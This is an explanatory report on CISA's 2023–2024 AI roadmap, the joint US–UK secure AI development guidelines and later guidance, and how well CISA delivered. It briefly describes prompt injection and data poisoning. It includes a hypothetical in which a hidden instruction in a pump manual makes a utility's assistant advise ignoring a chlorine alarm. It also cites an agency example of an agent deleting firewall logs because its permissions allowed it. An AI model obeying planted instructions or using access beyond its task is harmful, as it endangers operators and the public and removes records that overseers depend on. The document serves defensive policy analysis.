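# CISA's 2023 Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence and Its Oversight by the House Homeland Security Committee

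## What CISA promised in its AI roadmap

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), defends civilian federal networks and coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, transport and communications whose failure would seriously harm the country. Congress created CISA in November 2018, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but it relies mainly on advice and voluntary cooperation when working with the companies and local governments that run most infrastructure.

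In November 2023 CISA (2023) published the "2023–2024 CISA Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence", its first plan for AI. The agency wanted to use AI in cyber defense, secure AI systems against attack, and deter people from using AI against critical infrastructure. It divided the work into five "lines of effort" with 24 objectives in all, and gave each line its own intended outcomes and measure of progress.

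### The executive order behind it

CISA released the roadmap on November 14, fifteen days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. In CISA's press release, *DHS Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Releases Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas presented the plan as part of the department's response to the order.

Biden assigned most of the relevant work to the Secretary of Homeland Security rather than to CISA by name, as the text in the Federal Register (2023) shows, and he set deadlines:

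- **Late January 2024, then every year:** the agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector had to send the Secretary an assessment of AI's risks there. They were to work with CISA's director on risks that cross sectors.
- **Late April 2024:** the Secretary had to build the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), into safety guidelines for infrastructure operators. By the same date the Secretary had to complete a pilot project using AI to find and fix vulnerabilities in government software.
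- **Late July 2024:** the Secretary owed the White House a report on the pilot, including any flaws that AI had helped to find and fix, and a plan for persuading other countries to adopt the infrastructure guidelines.

CISA also had a role in preparing advice for federal agencies on red teaming, which means attacking a system as an adversary would to find its flaws. Under another clause, White House officials had 240 days after the infrastructure guidelines were completed to coordinate steps toward making all or part of them mandatory.

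In its answers to frequently asked questions about the roadmap, CISA said it was responsible for much of this program: assessing risks to infrastructure, writing guidance for operators, developing red teaming recommendations and testing AI tools on federal systems. President Trump eliminated the Biden administration's AI policies immediately on returning to office, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The AGORA policy database's entry *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* lists the order behind the program as defunct. CISA's copy of the roadmap is now stamped "ARCHIVE".

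### What the House committee can do

The House Committee on Homeland Security oversees CISA. House rules give it jurisdiction over the organization and management of DHS and, since January 2023, explicitly over the department's cybersecurity functions. In the Congress of 2023–24 it had 33 members, 18 Republicans and 15 Democrats, according to the committee's *House Report 118-967*. The Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection, one of its six subcommittees, has the main responsibility for CISA.

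Committee members can call CISA's leaders to a hearing. In January 2026 they questioned the acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, about the agency's workforce and readiness, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Examine Responsibilities of CISA, TSA, S&T in Combating Evolving Threats* (2026). After a hearing, they can send witnesses written "questions for the record", which the official transcript reproduces with the answers. Between hearings, they can request documents or briefings by letter and ask GAO for an audit. They can also draft legislation that orders CISA to do something or to report on it. The committee cannot itself reward or punish CISA through its budget, because the House Appropriations Committee writes the bill that funds the agency.

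The House Homeland Security Committee had named AI as a subject for oversight nine months before CISA wrote its roadmap. House Committee on Homeland Security's *Authorization and Oversight Plan of the Committee on Homeland Security* (2023), in the version put before members that February, includes a commitment to examine the government's preparations for AI's impact on cybersecurity. It also includes a test for CISA, which was to "quantitatively exhibit its value-add" in protecting federal networks and infrastructure. The committee adopted the plan, with amendments, by 17 votes to 14, according to House Committee on Homeland Security's *Committee Action* (2023).

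### The premise: AI is software

Nearly everything in the roadmap is based on the idea that AI systems are a kind of software, so existing security practice applies to them. Two CISA officials, Lai and Spring, had made this argument in August 2023. Their *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* said that AI developers should start with the precautions already expected of other software developers. "Secure by design" means that a product's maker, rather than its customer, is responsible for making it secure. By October, CISA and 13 other governments had explicitly extended their secure by design guidance to the makers of AI systems, according to Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023).

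Lai and Spring concluded that flaws in AI systems should get identifiers in the public catalog of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, as flaws in other software do. They also concluded that a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components of a piece of software, should cover AI models and the data they depend on, and that programs that open model files should guard against malicious code hidden inside them.

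Their main argument is that holes in ordinary software should be fixed first. An attacker who wants to change a model's output could craft a deceptive input, such as an image that makes a car's vision system misread the road. But the attacker could also break into the server through an unpatched hole in ordinary software, which criminals have had decades of practice doing. Hardening the model does little good while attackers can still get in that way.

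This premise is persuasive as a way of ordering the work but less complete as an account of the problem. Lai and Spring conceded that deceptive inputs differ in practice from the input errors programmers know how to handle, and that some safeguards for AI were still being developed. When a model misreads an image, there may be no faulty line of code for the vendor to patch. The premise appealed to CISA because the agency could extend programs it already ran instead of creating new ones. A few months later, Spring (2024) took the same approach to federal purchasing, proposing that NIST's updates on generative AI be added to the standard form on which vendors attest to secure development.

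### Using AI in CISA's own work

The first line of effort has six objectives and covers CISA's own use of AI. The agency promised to set up governance for that use, starting with its own version of the NIST framework and workplace rules for generative tools. It would create an inventory of its AI uses, from office software to proposed collections of training data, and rank them by their value to the mission. It also promised a strategy for adopting newer AI tools, including a secure testbed, and procedures for handling incidents and providing redress when AI use went wrong. A fifth objective addressed bias and included public notice of the inventory.

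The inventory was only partly a new commitment. An executive order of December 2020, which CISA lists in the roadmap's appendix, had already told federal agencies to inventory their AI uses and share the results with the public. CISA added a promise to review and prioritize the entries. Evidence that it did so would show more about its progress on this objective than the existence of a list.

The sixth objective was to deploy AI for cyber defense, including to detect vulnerabilities in critical government software. This overlaps with the pilot project in Biden's order, but the order is stricter. It required DHS to complete a pilot within 180 days and report what it had found and fixed, while CISA promised to "explore" testing and deploying such tools and to document the lessons.

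### Assuring AI systems

The second line of effort, which also has six objectives, covers AI that others build and run. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a CISA presentation (Harrison, 2024), gives an example of AI technology for each of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as grid stabilization for energy, flow controls for dams, and wastewater treatment for water systems. CISA promised to assess how adopting such tools might expose a sector to failures or attacks, and to consult operators about their difficulties. The wording of the first promise closely follows the order.

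It then made several promises that an outsider could check:

- CISA would evaluate SBOM tools, including file formats and the software that collects and translates the lists, to confirm that they cover AI.
- It would write guidance on buying, building and running secure AI systems, and work it into its Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a common set of protections that it recommends to infrastructure operators.
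- It would put an AI flaw through its coordinated vulnerability disclosure process as an operational test. In that process the finder of a flaw reports it, and the maker gets a chance to fix it before the details become public.
- It would add suitable findings about AI weaknesses to the National Vulnerability Database and write guidance on red teaming AI, particularly open-source software.
- It would bring AI into its Secure by Design program, with a supporting stream of research.

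The disclosure trial is the most interesting of these because it would test the premise that AI fits existing practice. The disclosure process was built for products with identifiable defects and a vendor who can issue a patch. If it could handle a flaw in a model's learned behavior without trouble, that would be good evidence for the premise. If not, CISA would learn where existing practice doesn't fit AI.

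In the title of its SBOM objective, CISA promises to "capture the breadth of AI systems used across the federal enterprise", but the only action listed under it is to evaluate tools. CISA could finish that evaluation and still not know which AI systems federal agencies use.

CISA notes in the roadmap that AI specialists and security specialists use "assurance" in incompatible ways, and it uses the word in both senses wherever the text does not specify one. In security, assurance is the degree of confidence that a system's protections enforce its security policy. The AI sense is much broader and includes outcomes that are valid, explainable, ethical and fair. The promises in this line of effort are nearly all about security, so a critic who expected CISA to certify AI systems as fair would be holding it to something it never planned in detail.

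The term "red teaming" also has two meanings. In Biden's order, it includes looking for harmful or discriminatory outputs from an AI system, while CISA's traditional red teams try to break into an organization's network and see whether anyone notices. CISA planned to start where the two overlap, by applying established software testing principles to AI, and to add more specialized skills later.

### Protecting infrastructure from malicious AI

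The third line of effort has three objectives: to work with the companies that develop AI tools, to share information about AI-driven threats, and to assess the risks that AI poses to infrastructure. Some of the structure for this work already existed, as an AI working group under the information technology industry's coordinating council had been advising CISA since March 2023.

The new element was JCDC.AI, an AI effort within the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's program for working with companies on cyber threats. CISA planned to use it for sharing information and possibly for joint planning between AI providers and infrastructure operators. The intended outcomes included tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated incident, and a guide to managing AI risks to infrastructure. CISA itself made few dated promises, but in its answers to frequently asked questions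 it said that JCDC.AI would hold exercises during 2024, that JCDC.AI members would comment on a draft playbook for responding to AI incidents, and that CISA would publish the playbook late that year.

The contents of this line of effort do not quite match its title. "Malicious use of AI" suggests criminals or foreign states using AI to attack a power company. But CISA set up JCDC.AI to deal with threats and vulnerabilities "affecting AI systems", and the first outcome it lists is the protection of AI systems from manipulation. Attacks that use AI call for different defenses than attacks on AI systems. A utility that uses no AI still has to worry about being attacked with it, and this line of effort offers such a utility mainly shared warnings, exercises and published advice.

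### Partners and staff

The five objectives of the fourth line of effort concern coordination. CISA would support a common DHS approach to AI, take part in interagency meetings, develop policy positions, align its strategy with the rest of the government's, and write security guidance with international partners. Within two weeks of the roadmap's release, CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) released such guidance, the "Guidelines for Secure AI System Development" (the joint guidelines), which CISA (2023) announced on November 26.

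In the fifth line of effort, CISA set four objectives for its workforce: connecting the AI experts it already had, recruiting more, training its employees as a whole, and including law, ethics and policy in that training. It did not say how many people it would hire or when the training would take place.

### How CISA proposed to measure progress

Each line of effort comes with a single measure.

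| Line of effort | Objectives | CISA's measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Use AI in CISA's work | 6 | More responsible uses of AI tools across CISA's workflows | Activity: how much CISA uses AI |
| 2. Assure AI systems | 6 | Greater adherence to CISA's guidance on AI risk and deployment | Effect: whether others change what they do |
| 3. Protect infrastructure from malicious AI | 3 | Number of publications and engagements | Activity: how much CISA publishes and meets |
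| 4. Work with partners and the public | 5 | Share of AI guidance and policy documents written with partners | Activity: how CISA produces documents |
| 5. Expand AI expertise | 4 | More AI expertise in the workforce | Capacity: what CISA's staff know |

Only the second measure tracks whether anyone outside CISA acted on its work. It is also the hardest to apply, since following the guidance is voluntary for most operators and CISA did not explain how it would find out whether they had. The third is the easiest to apply but the least informative, because it counts a brief meeting the same as a major risk guide, and the total can rise in a year when attacks on infrastructure also rise. The fourth could improve if CISA merely published less on its own.

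None of the five measures has a baseline or a numerical target. CISA called them "notional" and deferred more specific ones to its annual operating plans. It also admitted that it is "challenging" to find good measures of effectiveness (whether the work made a difference), as opposed to measures of performance (whether the work was done).

This is difficult, but CISA had recently done better. In its cybersecurity plan for fiscal years 2024 to 2026, CISA (2023) proposed to track how quickly it detects intruders and how long known vulnerabilities stay unfixed. Those measures also lack target figures, but they describe something that matters to a victim. In *CISA 2024-2026 Strategic Plan*, Peterson (2023) judged them much better than the agency's earlier measures. Peterson, a specialist in industrial security, had long complained that CISA criticized others without examining itself. GAO had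 recommended outcome-oriented measures for CISA's reorganization, as ExecutiveGov reported. In a separate audit, GAO found that CISA had no metrics for its support to the communications sector, according to Defense Daily's *CISA Lacks Metrics To Assess Support For Communications Sector, GAO Says*.

The roadmap's objectives are therefore a better basis for judging it than its measures. Some objectives name a product or event that an outsider can verify, such as the inventory, the disclosure trial or the tabletop exercises. Others are so loose that CISA could hardly fail to meet them, such as a commitment to attend interagency meetings. The firmest deadlines are in Biden's order. Even completing every deliverable would not establish whether a water utility or a federal network had become any safer, which the committee had asked CISA to show in numbers.

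The evidence for that would have to come from the specific measures in the annual operating plans. On the web page for its agency-wide *Strategic Plan*, CISA describes the detailed measures it was developing as internal, so it may not have meant the public to see the ones in the operating plans. Members of the committee could ask for them.

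## The joint guidelines with Britain for building secure AI systems

In the roadmap, CISA promised to work with foreign partners, and it then wrote the joint guidelines with Britain's NCSC. They cover the whole life of an AI system in about 20 pages. CISA published them on November 26, 2023, and the NCSC did so the next day. The two agencies described the authorship slightly differently. In NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, the British agency called the guidelines "UK-developed", while CISA's director, Jen Easterly, spoke of a collaboration led by both agencies.

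### Who signed, and who has to comply

NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* lists the NCSC, CISA and 21 partners, for a total of 23 agencies from 18 countries. Three of the agencies are from the United States (CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI), and Estonia, Japan and Poland have two each. The title of a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines*, implies one country too many. The NCSC's press release omits Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs from its list. Seventeen companies and research groups also contributed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) notes that China did not sign.

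The guidelines are voluntary, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advised AI developers to compare their practices with them. Many state and federal laws require "reasonable" or "appropriate" security, and what that means for AI is largely unsettled. The firm said regulators could use the guidelines to interpret those requirements, but cited no case in which they had done so.

The agencies wrote the guidelines mainly for "providers", meaning anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. They use "AI" to mean machine learning of every kind, not just the most advanced models. They left tests of safety and fairness out of scope, so an executive quoted by SiliconANGLE was wrong to praise the guidelines for addressing bias.

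The guidelines' central principle is that providers should take responsibility for the security of customers further down the supply chain, who usually can't see enough of a system to judge its risks. If a provider can't remove a risk, it should tell its customers about it and advise them on using the product safely.

### What the agencies recommend at each stage

AI systems are vulnerable to attacks that do not work on ordinary software. In prompt injection, attackers plant instructions in text that a language model will read, hoping the model will follow them. In data poisoning, they corrupt the data a model learns from. The guidelines combine defenses against such attacks with ordinary security practices, arranged in four stages. They set no test of compliance, so a reviewer has to look for evidence that each practice was followed.

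**Secure design.** Before building anything, a provider should establish that AI is the right tool for the task. It should then work out who might attack the system and what would happen if the model behaved unexpectedly. The choice of model is partly a security decision, since simpler models can be easier to interpret than large ones. A provider that relies on another company's model should examine that company's security first. It should scan and isolate any model it downloads, since the file may contain malicious code. If the AI can trigger actions, such as changing files, the provider should restrict which ones, so that an attacker can't trick the model into deleting records, for example.

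A reviewer could ask for the threat assessment and compare its date with the start of development. If the provider wrote it after development started, or left out poisoning and prompt injection, it probably skipped the step. The reviewer could check the limits on actions more easily, by asking the system to do something it shouldn't be able to do.

Poisoned data and tampered components are the main dangers during secure development. Providers should hold AI suppliers to the same standards as other software suppliers and have an alternative ready for critical systems. They should track models, data and prompts, and be able to restore a known good version. They should also document where training data came from, what the model is for and how it might fail, using tools such as software bills of materials (SBOMs). The agencies expect "technical debt", the shortcuts that save developers time now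 but create more work later, to be high in AI because development moves fast and there are few established protocols.

To check this, a reviewer could pick one model in use and ask for its history, including the data used to build it. Asking the team to restore last month's version would be a better test than reading its backup policy.

**Secure deployment.** An attacker can steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, or use repeated queries to reconstruct that behavior or the training data. Providers should control access to the model and watch for suspicious queries. As soon as they finish training a model, they should publish a cryptographic hash of its files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. They should release a system only after security tests such as red teaming, make the safest settings the default, give customers audit logs at no extra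 charge, and prepare for incidents.

Much of what the guidelines recommend leaves good evidence. A reviewer can recompute the hash, install the product to check its default settings, and see whether the red team reported before the release.

**Secure operation and maintenance.** A model's performance can worsen without any attack, for example when its inputs drift away from its training data. Providers should monitor outputs for both sudden and gradual changes, and log inputs as far as privacy rules permit. They should deliver updates automatically by default, but test each major update as they would a new version, since changes to the model, data or prompts can alter the system's behavior. They should also let outside researchers look for flaws and report them.

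A reviewer could send a few known hostile inputs and check whether they appear in the logs, then ask for the test results from before and after the last update.

### An illustration: a water utility's assistant

To see how the responsibilities are divided, suppose a water utility builds an assistant to answer operators' questions from equipment manuals, maintenance records and plant readings, using a language model that runs on another company's servers. The utility is a provider under the agencies' definition because it puts the assistant into service under its own name. It is also the model company's customer.

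| Stage | The model company | The utility |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Build in protections; disclose the risks that remain | Decide whether an assistant is the right tool; keep it away from pump and valve controls |
| Development | Secure and document the model and its training data | Vet the model company; document its own prompts and sources; plan for losing the service |
| Deployment | Protect the weights and the connection; red team the model; supply logs | Test the whole assistant; control who can use it; explain its limits to operators |
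| Operation | Watch for attacks; let customers preview model updates | Log questions and answers; retest after updates; report problems |

Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a pump manual, and a water utility's AI assistant tells an operator to ignore a chlorine alarm. The company that built the model should have made it harder to fool and warned the utility of what it couldn't prevent. But only the utility knew which documents the assistant would read and what an operator might do with a wrong answer, so it should have screened the manual and trained operators to check alarms against their instruments.

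The arrangement is weakest when the model company can disclose a risk but not remove it. After disclosure, the utility bears the risk, and a small utility may employ nobody who can judge it. The agencies cite that lack of expertise as their reason for putting the burden on providers. A reviewer would also find it much easier to inspect how the utility meets its responsibilities, since the model company need not open its records unless a contract or some other rule requires it.

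### Criticism that the advice was nothing new

The trade press was not very impressed. SiliconANGLE called the guidelines a "curious collection of common sense suggestions" and "the barest of outlines", but said a company could build its own security playbook from them. AppleInsider's *New multi-national AI security guidelines are toothless and weak* complained that they lacked firm action points, and Dark Reading's *CISA, NCSC Offer a Road Map, Not Rules* noted that the agencies had not made them mandatory. In *NCSC AI development guidelines fall short, security experts say*, Winder quoted the security researcher Joseph Thacker, who liked the focus on AI but found the practical advice "still pretty vague". Another expert, Hughes, thought the guidelines offered little to organizations that already had decent security.

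The overlap with ordinary practice was deliberate. The agencies write that they aligned the guidelines closely with existing guidance, including NIST's framework for secure software development, and that providers should use them alongside established practice. Lai and Spring had also started from the premise that AI is software.

That is a reasonable answer to the criticism that the guidelines are unoriginal, but they are still vague. The agencies call for "appropriate" access controls and "appropriate and effective" security evaluation without saying how much is enough, so two reviewers could read the same red team report and disagree about whether the provider had followed the advice.

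### Later guidance

*Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, by Claire W, commits the NCSC and CISA to reviewing the guidelines regularly. The agencies and their partners have since published more specific guidance, none of which creates a legal duty by itself. CISA says *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, from April 2024, is for organizations that run AI systems developed elsewhere.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) came closest to something a reviewer could check. Its 13 principles assign duties to developers, operators and those who control data, and also cover disposing of the model and its data at the end of a system's life. The code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. For example, developers who train on public data shall document where it came from. They should also record details such as each web page's address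 and the date they collected it, so that they can later tell whether a poisoned page reached their model. The water utility would be a "system operator" and would have to test the assistant before putting it into service, and justify in writing any use of a poorly documented model. But these requirements apply only to organizations that choose to adopt the code.

The UK government promised in its *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025) to submit the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) as the basis for a global standard. ETSI first published it as a technical specification. After consulting national standards bodies from more than 30 European countries, ETSI raised it to a full European Standard, EN 304 223, which it announced in January (ETSI, 2026). ETSI's *A world first* (2026) credits both the joint guidelines and the British code as foundations, and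 describes the standard as support for carrying out the security provisions of the EU AI Act. The standard does not have the force of law, and ETSI only encourages its adoption, but a customer could make it binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

CISA's work in 2025 dealt with data and industrial equipment. In May, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced a guide that CISA had written with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and foreign partners. The guide, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), contains ten practices, such as signing datasets cryptographically and keeping a record of changes that nobody can alter undetected. It also gives customers a specific assurance to request from a model developer, namely that its training data contained no known compromised material. The word "known" weakens this assurance, since a developer that had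 barely checked its data could honestly give it.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published with Australia and other partners in December 2025, is the most useful of these documents for the water utility. Operational technology is the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes, such as pumps and valves. The agencies advise that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for this equipment. They also advise that the plant should send data out to the AI rather than give it a standing connection inward, and that operators should be able to fall back on manual control or conventional automation. Buyers should negotiate for details of any AI in a product, notice if the vendor learns that it can give improper advice, and the ability to turn it off. A fictional example about maintaining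 a generator includes numerical targets that a reviewer could check, such as 25% less downtime. The agencies state that all of this guidance is voluntary.

If the utility let the assistant act for itself, it would need further advice. CISA (2026), the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain released guidance in May 2026 on "agentic" AI, meaning systems that plan and act without continuous human direction. In an example from the version published by ASD's ACSC, Australia's cyber security agency, an organization gives an agent broad access so that it can install security patches. An insider also asks it to clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes them because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks, with the narrowest possible permissions, and requiring human approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse.

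The guidelines also advise organizations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks, because AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems". The British government justified its AI code by pointing to AI's "distinct differences to software". The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Britain intended the AI code as an addendum to its general code for software.

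## What CISA delivered

CISA did most of the work that came with a deadline. It finished the pilot project on finding software flaws with AI, coordinated risk assessments covering every infrastructure sector, held two exercises and published a playbook for sharing information about AI incidents. For many of the promises without deadlines, there is no known public record of what CISA did. It may have kept them anyway, since an agency can evaluate a tool or train its staff without announcing it.

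### AI in CISA's own work

From late 2023 to early 2024, CISA tested whether products that use AI find vulnerabilities better than products that don't. CISA's *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection*, a two-part fact sheet on the design and findings, says the team picked a task with a testable definition of accuracy, within a service CISA already offered. The team concentrated on newer products, such as those built on large language models, and considered only products available by the end of 2023. They then tested them in security assessments of federal networks and in a controlled environment.

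CISA concluded that AI worked best as a supplement to existing tools. Analysts sometimes needed a lot of time to learn a product that might bring a negligible improvement, and some tools behaved unpredictably in ways that were hard to troubleshoot. CISA supplied the report for DHS to deliver to the White House on July 26, 2024, the order's deadline.

Biden's order had asked for an account of the flaws that AI helped to find and fix. The public fact sheet doesn't list them, or give the number of products tested or any accuracy figures. Readers therefore can't tell how the AI products performed against the older ones, which is the comparison the pilot was meant to make.

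The findings are also out of date. In July 2026, *CISA uses Anthropic AI to hunt flaws in federal code* (Tarre, 2026) cited a Reuters report that CISA was running Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic, on the source code of federal software and had already found multiple vulnerabilities. This closely matches what CISA set out to do in the roadmap, though it came 18 months after the roadmap's term ended.

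CISA has also publicly disclosed its AI uses through a link on its web page *Artificial Intelligence*, but such an inventory can be wrong. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit published that February, examined the DHS inventory for 2022, which listed 21 uses of AI. Two concerned cybersecurity, but officials told the auditors that one of them wasn't AI. DHS had a process for reviewing entries but did not check whether they described AI.

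GAO then assessed the other one, a CISA tool that detects personal information in cyber threat data so that the agency doesn't share it unnecessarily. The auditors compared CISA's management of the tool with 11 practices from GAO's framework for accountable AI. CISA had fully implemented four and partly implemented five. It had not documented the sources of the data used to develop the tool, or assessed whether that data was reliable.

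GAO made eight recommendations, seven of them to CISA's director, and has closed all eight as implemented. The fixes date from September 2024 to January 2025. CISA now has a dashboard for analysts to monitor monthly, with measures such as the tool's rate of false detections and the time from detection to dissemination. These are much better measures than the roadmap's, which was an increase in uses of AI. But the audit covered only one tool and is more useful as a baseline than as a judgment of the roadmap. GAO began it in September 2022 and did not assess Biden's order, which came out late in the review.

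A year later, the DHS inspector general reviewed AI governance across the department and praised it for appointing a chief AI officer and taking inventories, but listed 20 areas for improvement, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025).

CISA had also promised workplace rules for generative AI. On January 27, 2026, Politico reported that the acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. CISA replied that he had permission to use the tool and that the use was "short-term and limited". In a letter to Gottumukkala, Grassley (2026), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, cited reports that DHS had reviewed whether the uploads exposed government information. He asked for the review, the uploaded documents and any guidance the acting director had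 received, and asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files. He set a deadline of February 19, but there is no known public reply.

CISA says Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT, but its account leaves unclear whether that permission covered contracting documents. If it did, the problem lies in the rules or in how easily a senior official can get an exception to them.

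### Assuring AI systems

Most of what CISA delivered was published guidance, including the joint guidelines and the documents that followed them. CISA had also promised strategic guidance on red teaming, with particular attention to open-source software. Its AI web page links to an article on fitting AI red teaming into established methods of software evaluation and another on applying the lessons of open-source software to open-source AI. Both articles address the subject, but they are a modest response to a promise of strategic guidance.

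Evidence that CISA kept its other promises is harder to find. The AI work that CISA featured on the page in September 2025 did not include an evaluation of SBOM tools, and the page's description of the Cybersecurity Performance Goals did not mention AI. CISA's measure for this line of effort was whether anyone follows its AI guidance, but it has published no known figures on this.

#### A worked example: the disclosure trial

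In objective 2.5 of the roadmap, CISA promised "an operational test of an AI vulnerability" in its coordinated disclosure process. The goal was for people outside the agency to understand how AI-specific vulnerabilities fit into that process.

Such a trial might start with a researcher who finds that a certain input makes a model reveal its training data. CISA would pass the report to the developer, agree on a publication date, and see whether the developer could fix the flaw or only reduce it. Afterward, CISA should record the flaw, the dates, and where the usual procedure didn't fit. It could publish the lessons without the technical details.

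There is no known public record of such a trial, but there are several projects that a reader could easily mistake for one:

- In CISA's 2024 pilot, AI was the tool for finding flaws. The promised trial needed a flaw in an AI system.
- The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is for leading AI companies that want a role in issuing identifiers for vulnerabilities. The program created it because AI may find flaws faster than the existing process can absorb them.
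- "Gold Eagle" is a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities discovered by AI. CISA manages it with the Treasury and the Department of War, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

The last two deal with the volume of software flaws that AI finds and wouldn't show how the process handles a flaw in AI itself, so the status of objective 2.5 is unknown. CISA could settle this by saying which flaw it used, which developer took part and when.

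### The sector risk assessments

Biden's order set a deadline for the agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector to assess AI's risks. To help them, CISA held a workshop in November 2023 and sent them a template and guidance in December. The guidance covered attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how people design or install AI. All the agencies submitted their assessments as required.

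GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a December report with the same main title as the February audit, judged how good they were. The auditors drew six activities from federal guidance and checked their list with experts, including some at DHS. They then read all 17 assessments, one for each of the 16 sectors and one for elections, and rated each activity as fully, partially or not addressed. None of the assessments fully covered all six, as GAO's counts show:

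| Activity | Fully addressed | Partially addressed | Not addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Identify potential risks | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Match those ways to the risks | 0 | 7 | 10 |

Risk depends on how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. Most assessments described the harm, but only one estimated the likelihood. Without both, a water agency might have no basis for deciding whether to deal first with a tampered model that misdoses chlorine or a chatbot that leaks customers' addresses.

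The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline and the shortage of data. CISA officials similarly said that the technology is too new to have much history on which to base estimates. That is a fair objection to precise probabilities, but a rough ranking would have been enough to set priorities. GAO also found that the template and guidance, which most agencies said they had followed, did not call for likelihood or the level of risk.

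GAO withheld the names of the sectors because the information might be sensitive. CISA is the lead agency for eight of the 16 sectors, as its director told a House appropriations subcommittee in April 2024 (Easterly (2024), in *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency*). None of the assessments, including those for CISA's sectors, rated the level of risk.

The consultation with industry went better, and 17 of the 18 industry councils that answered GAO's questionnaire said the lead agency had asked for their views on AI risks. DHS published its safety guidelines for infrastructure operators on April 26, 2024, within the order's deadline. It based them partly on CISA's analysis of the assessments, but nobody had ranked the risks on the list it used.

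In August 2024 CISA issued a better template, which let agencies express risks as percentages or rankings and match safeguards to particular uses. It still didn't fully cover the likelihood of those risks. GAO recommended that DHS fix this quickly and share the updated template with every lead agency in time for the next assessments in January 2025, and DHS agreed.

The recommendation was still open in February 2026, according to GAO. DHS said a March 2025 executive order from President Trump had paused the Biden-era policy on infrastructure security while the government reviewed it. The department now expects to finish by March 31, 2027, more than two years after the assessments the new template was supposed to improve.

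### Exercises and the playbook

On June 13, 2024, CISA held what it describes as the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. At a second exercise, it tested a draft of the playbook with AI companies and infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, participants were to work out what information they could share, how companies would respond to a multistage incident, and where their plans fell short. CISA released the first scenario but no known assessment of how the participants did.

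The roadmap described exercises on "AI-enhanced attacks", but the two that CISA held appear to have been mainly about protecting AI, since their stated aims concern incidents "involving an AI-enabled system".

CISA (2025) released the finished playbook on January 14, 2025, about two weeks later than promised. It explains how AI developers, providers and users can voluntarily share information about incidents and vulnerabilities with the government and each other. As far as is known, CISA has not published the number of incidents that companies have reported under the playbook, which would be the best evidence of its value.

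The playbook also depends on working relationships that DHS soon disrupted. Federal News Network reported in *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025) that the new Homeland Security Secretary, Kristi Noem, ended a key partnership council in March 2025, and that many of CISA's engagements with industry were on hold by June. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* that CISA was still setting up a new structure for coordinating with industry in September 2026.

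CISA's measure for this line of effort was the number of publications and engagements. Easterly gave part of that count in April 2024, when she told the appropriators that one CISA division had held more than 25 engagements on AI-driven threats. She didn't describe their results in her testimony.

### Partners and staff

With the joint guidelines and the later guidance, CISA fulfilled its promise to write security advice with foreign partners. This is probably the roadmap's best-documented objective. The rest of the fourth line of effort consisted of meetings and internal policy work, which leave little for an outsider to check.

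In August 2024, CISA named Lisa Einstein its first chief AI officer, CDO Magazine reported. The appointment gave the agency's AI work a leader, but it doesn't show whether AI expertise increased across the workforce. CISA has published no known count of its AI specialists from before or after the roadmap.

CISA's total staff fell from about 3,400 to 2,400 after President Trump returned to office. Government Executive's *Democrats press CISA's acting chief over major staffing cuts* (January 2026) put the loss at around a third in 12 months. A staffing chart that the House committee's senior Democrat entered into the hearing record listed 998 departures and 65 involuntary reassignments. These figures cover everyone from network defenders to emergency communications staff, so they don't show whether AI specialists left at a higher or lower rate than their colleagues.

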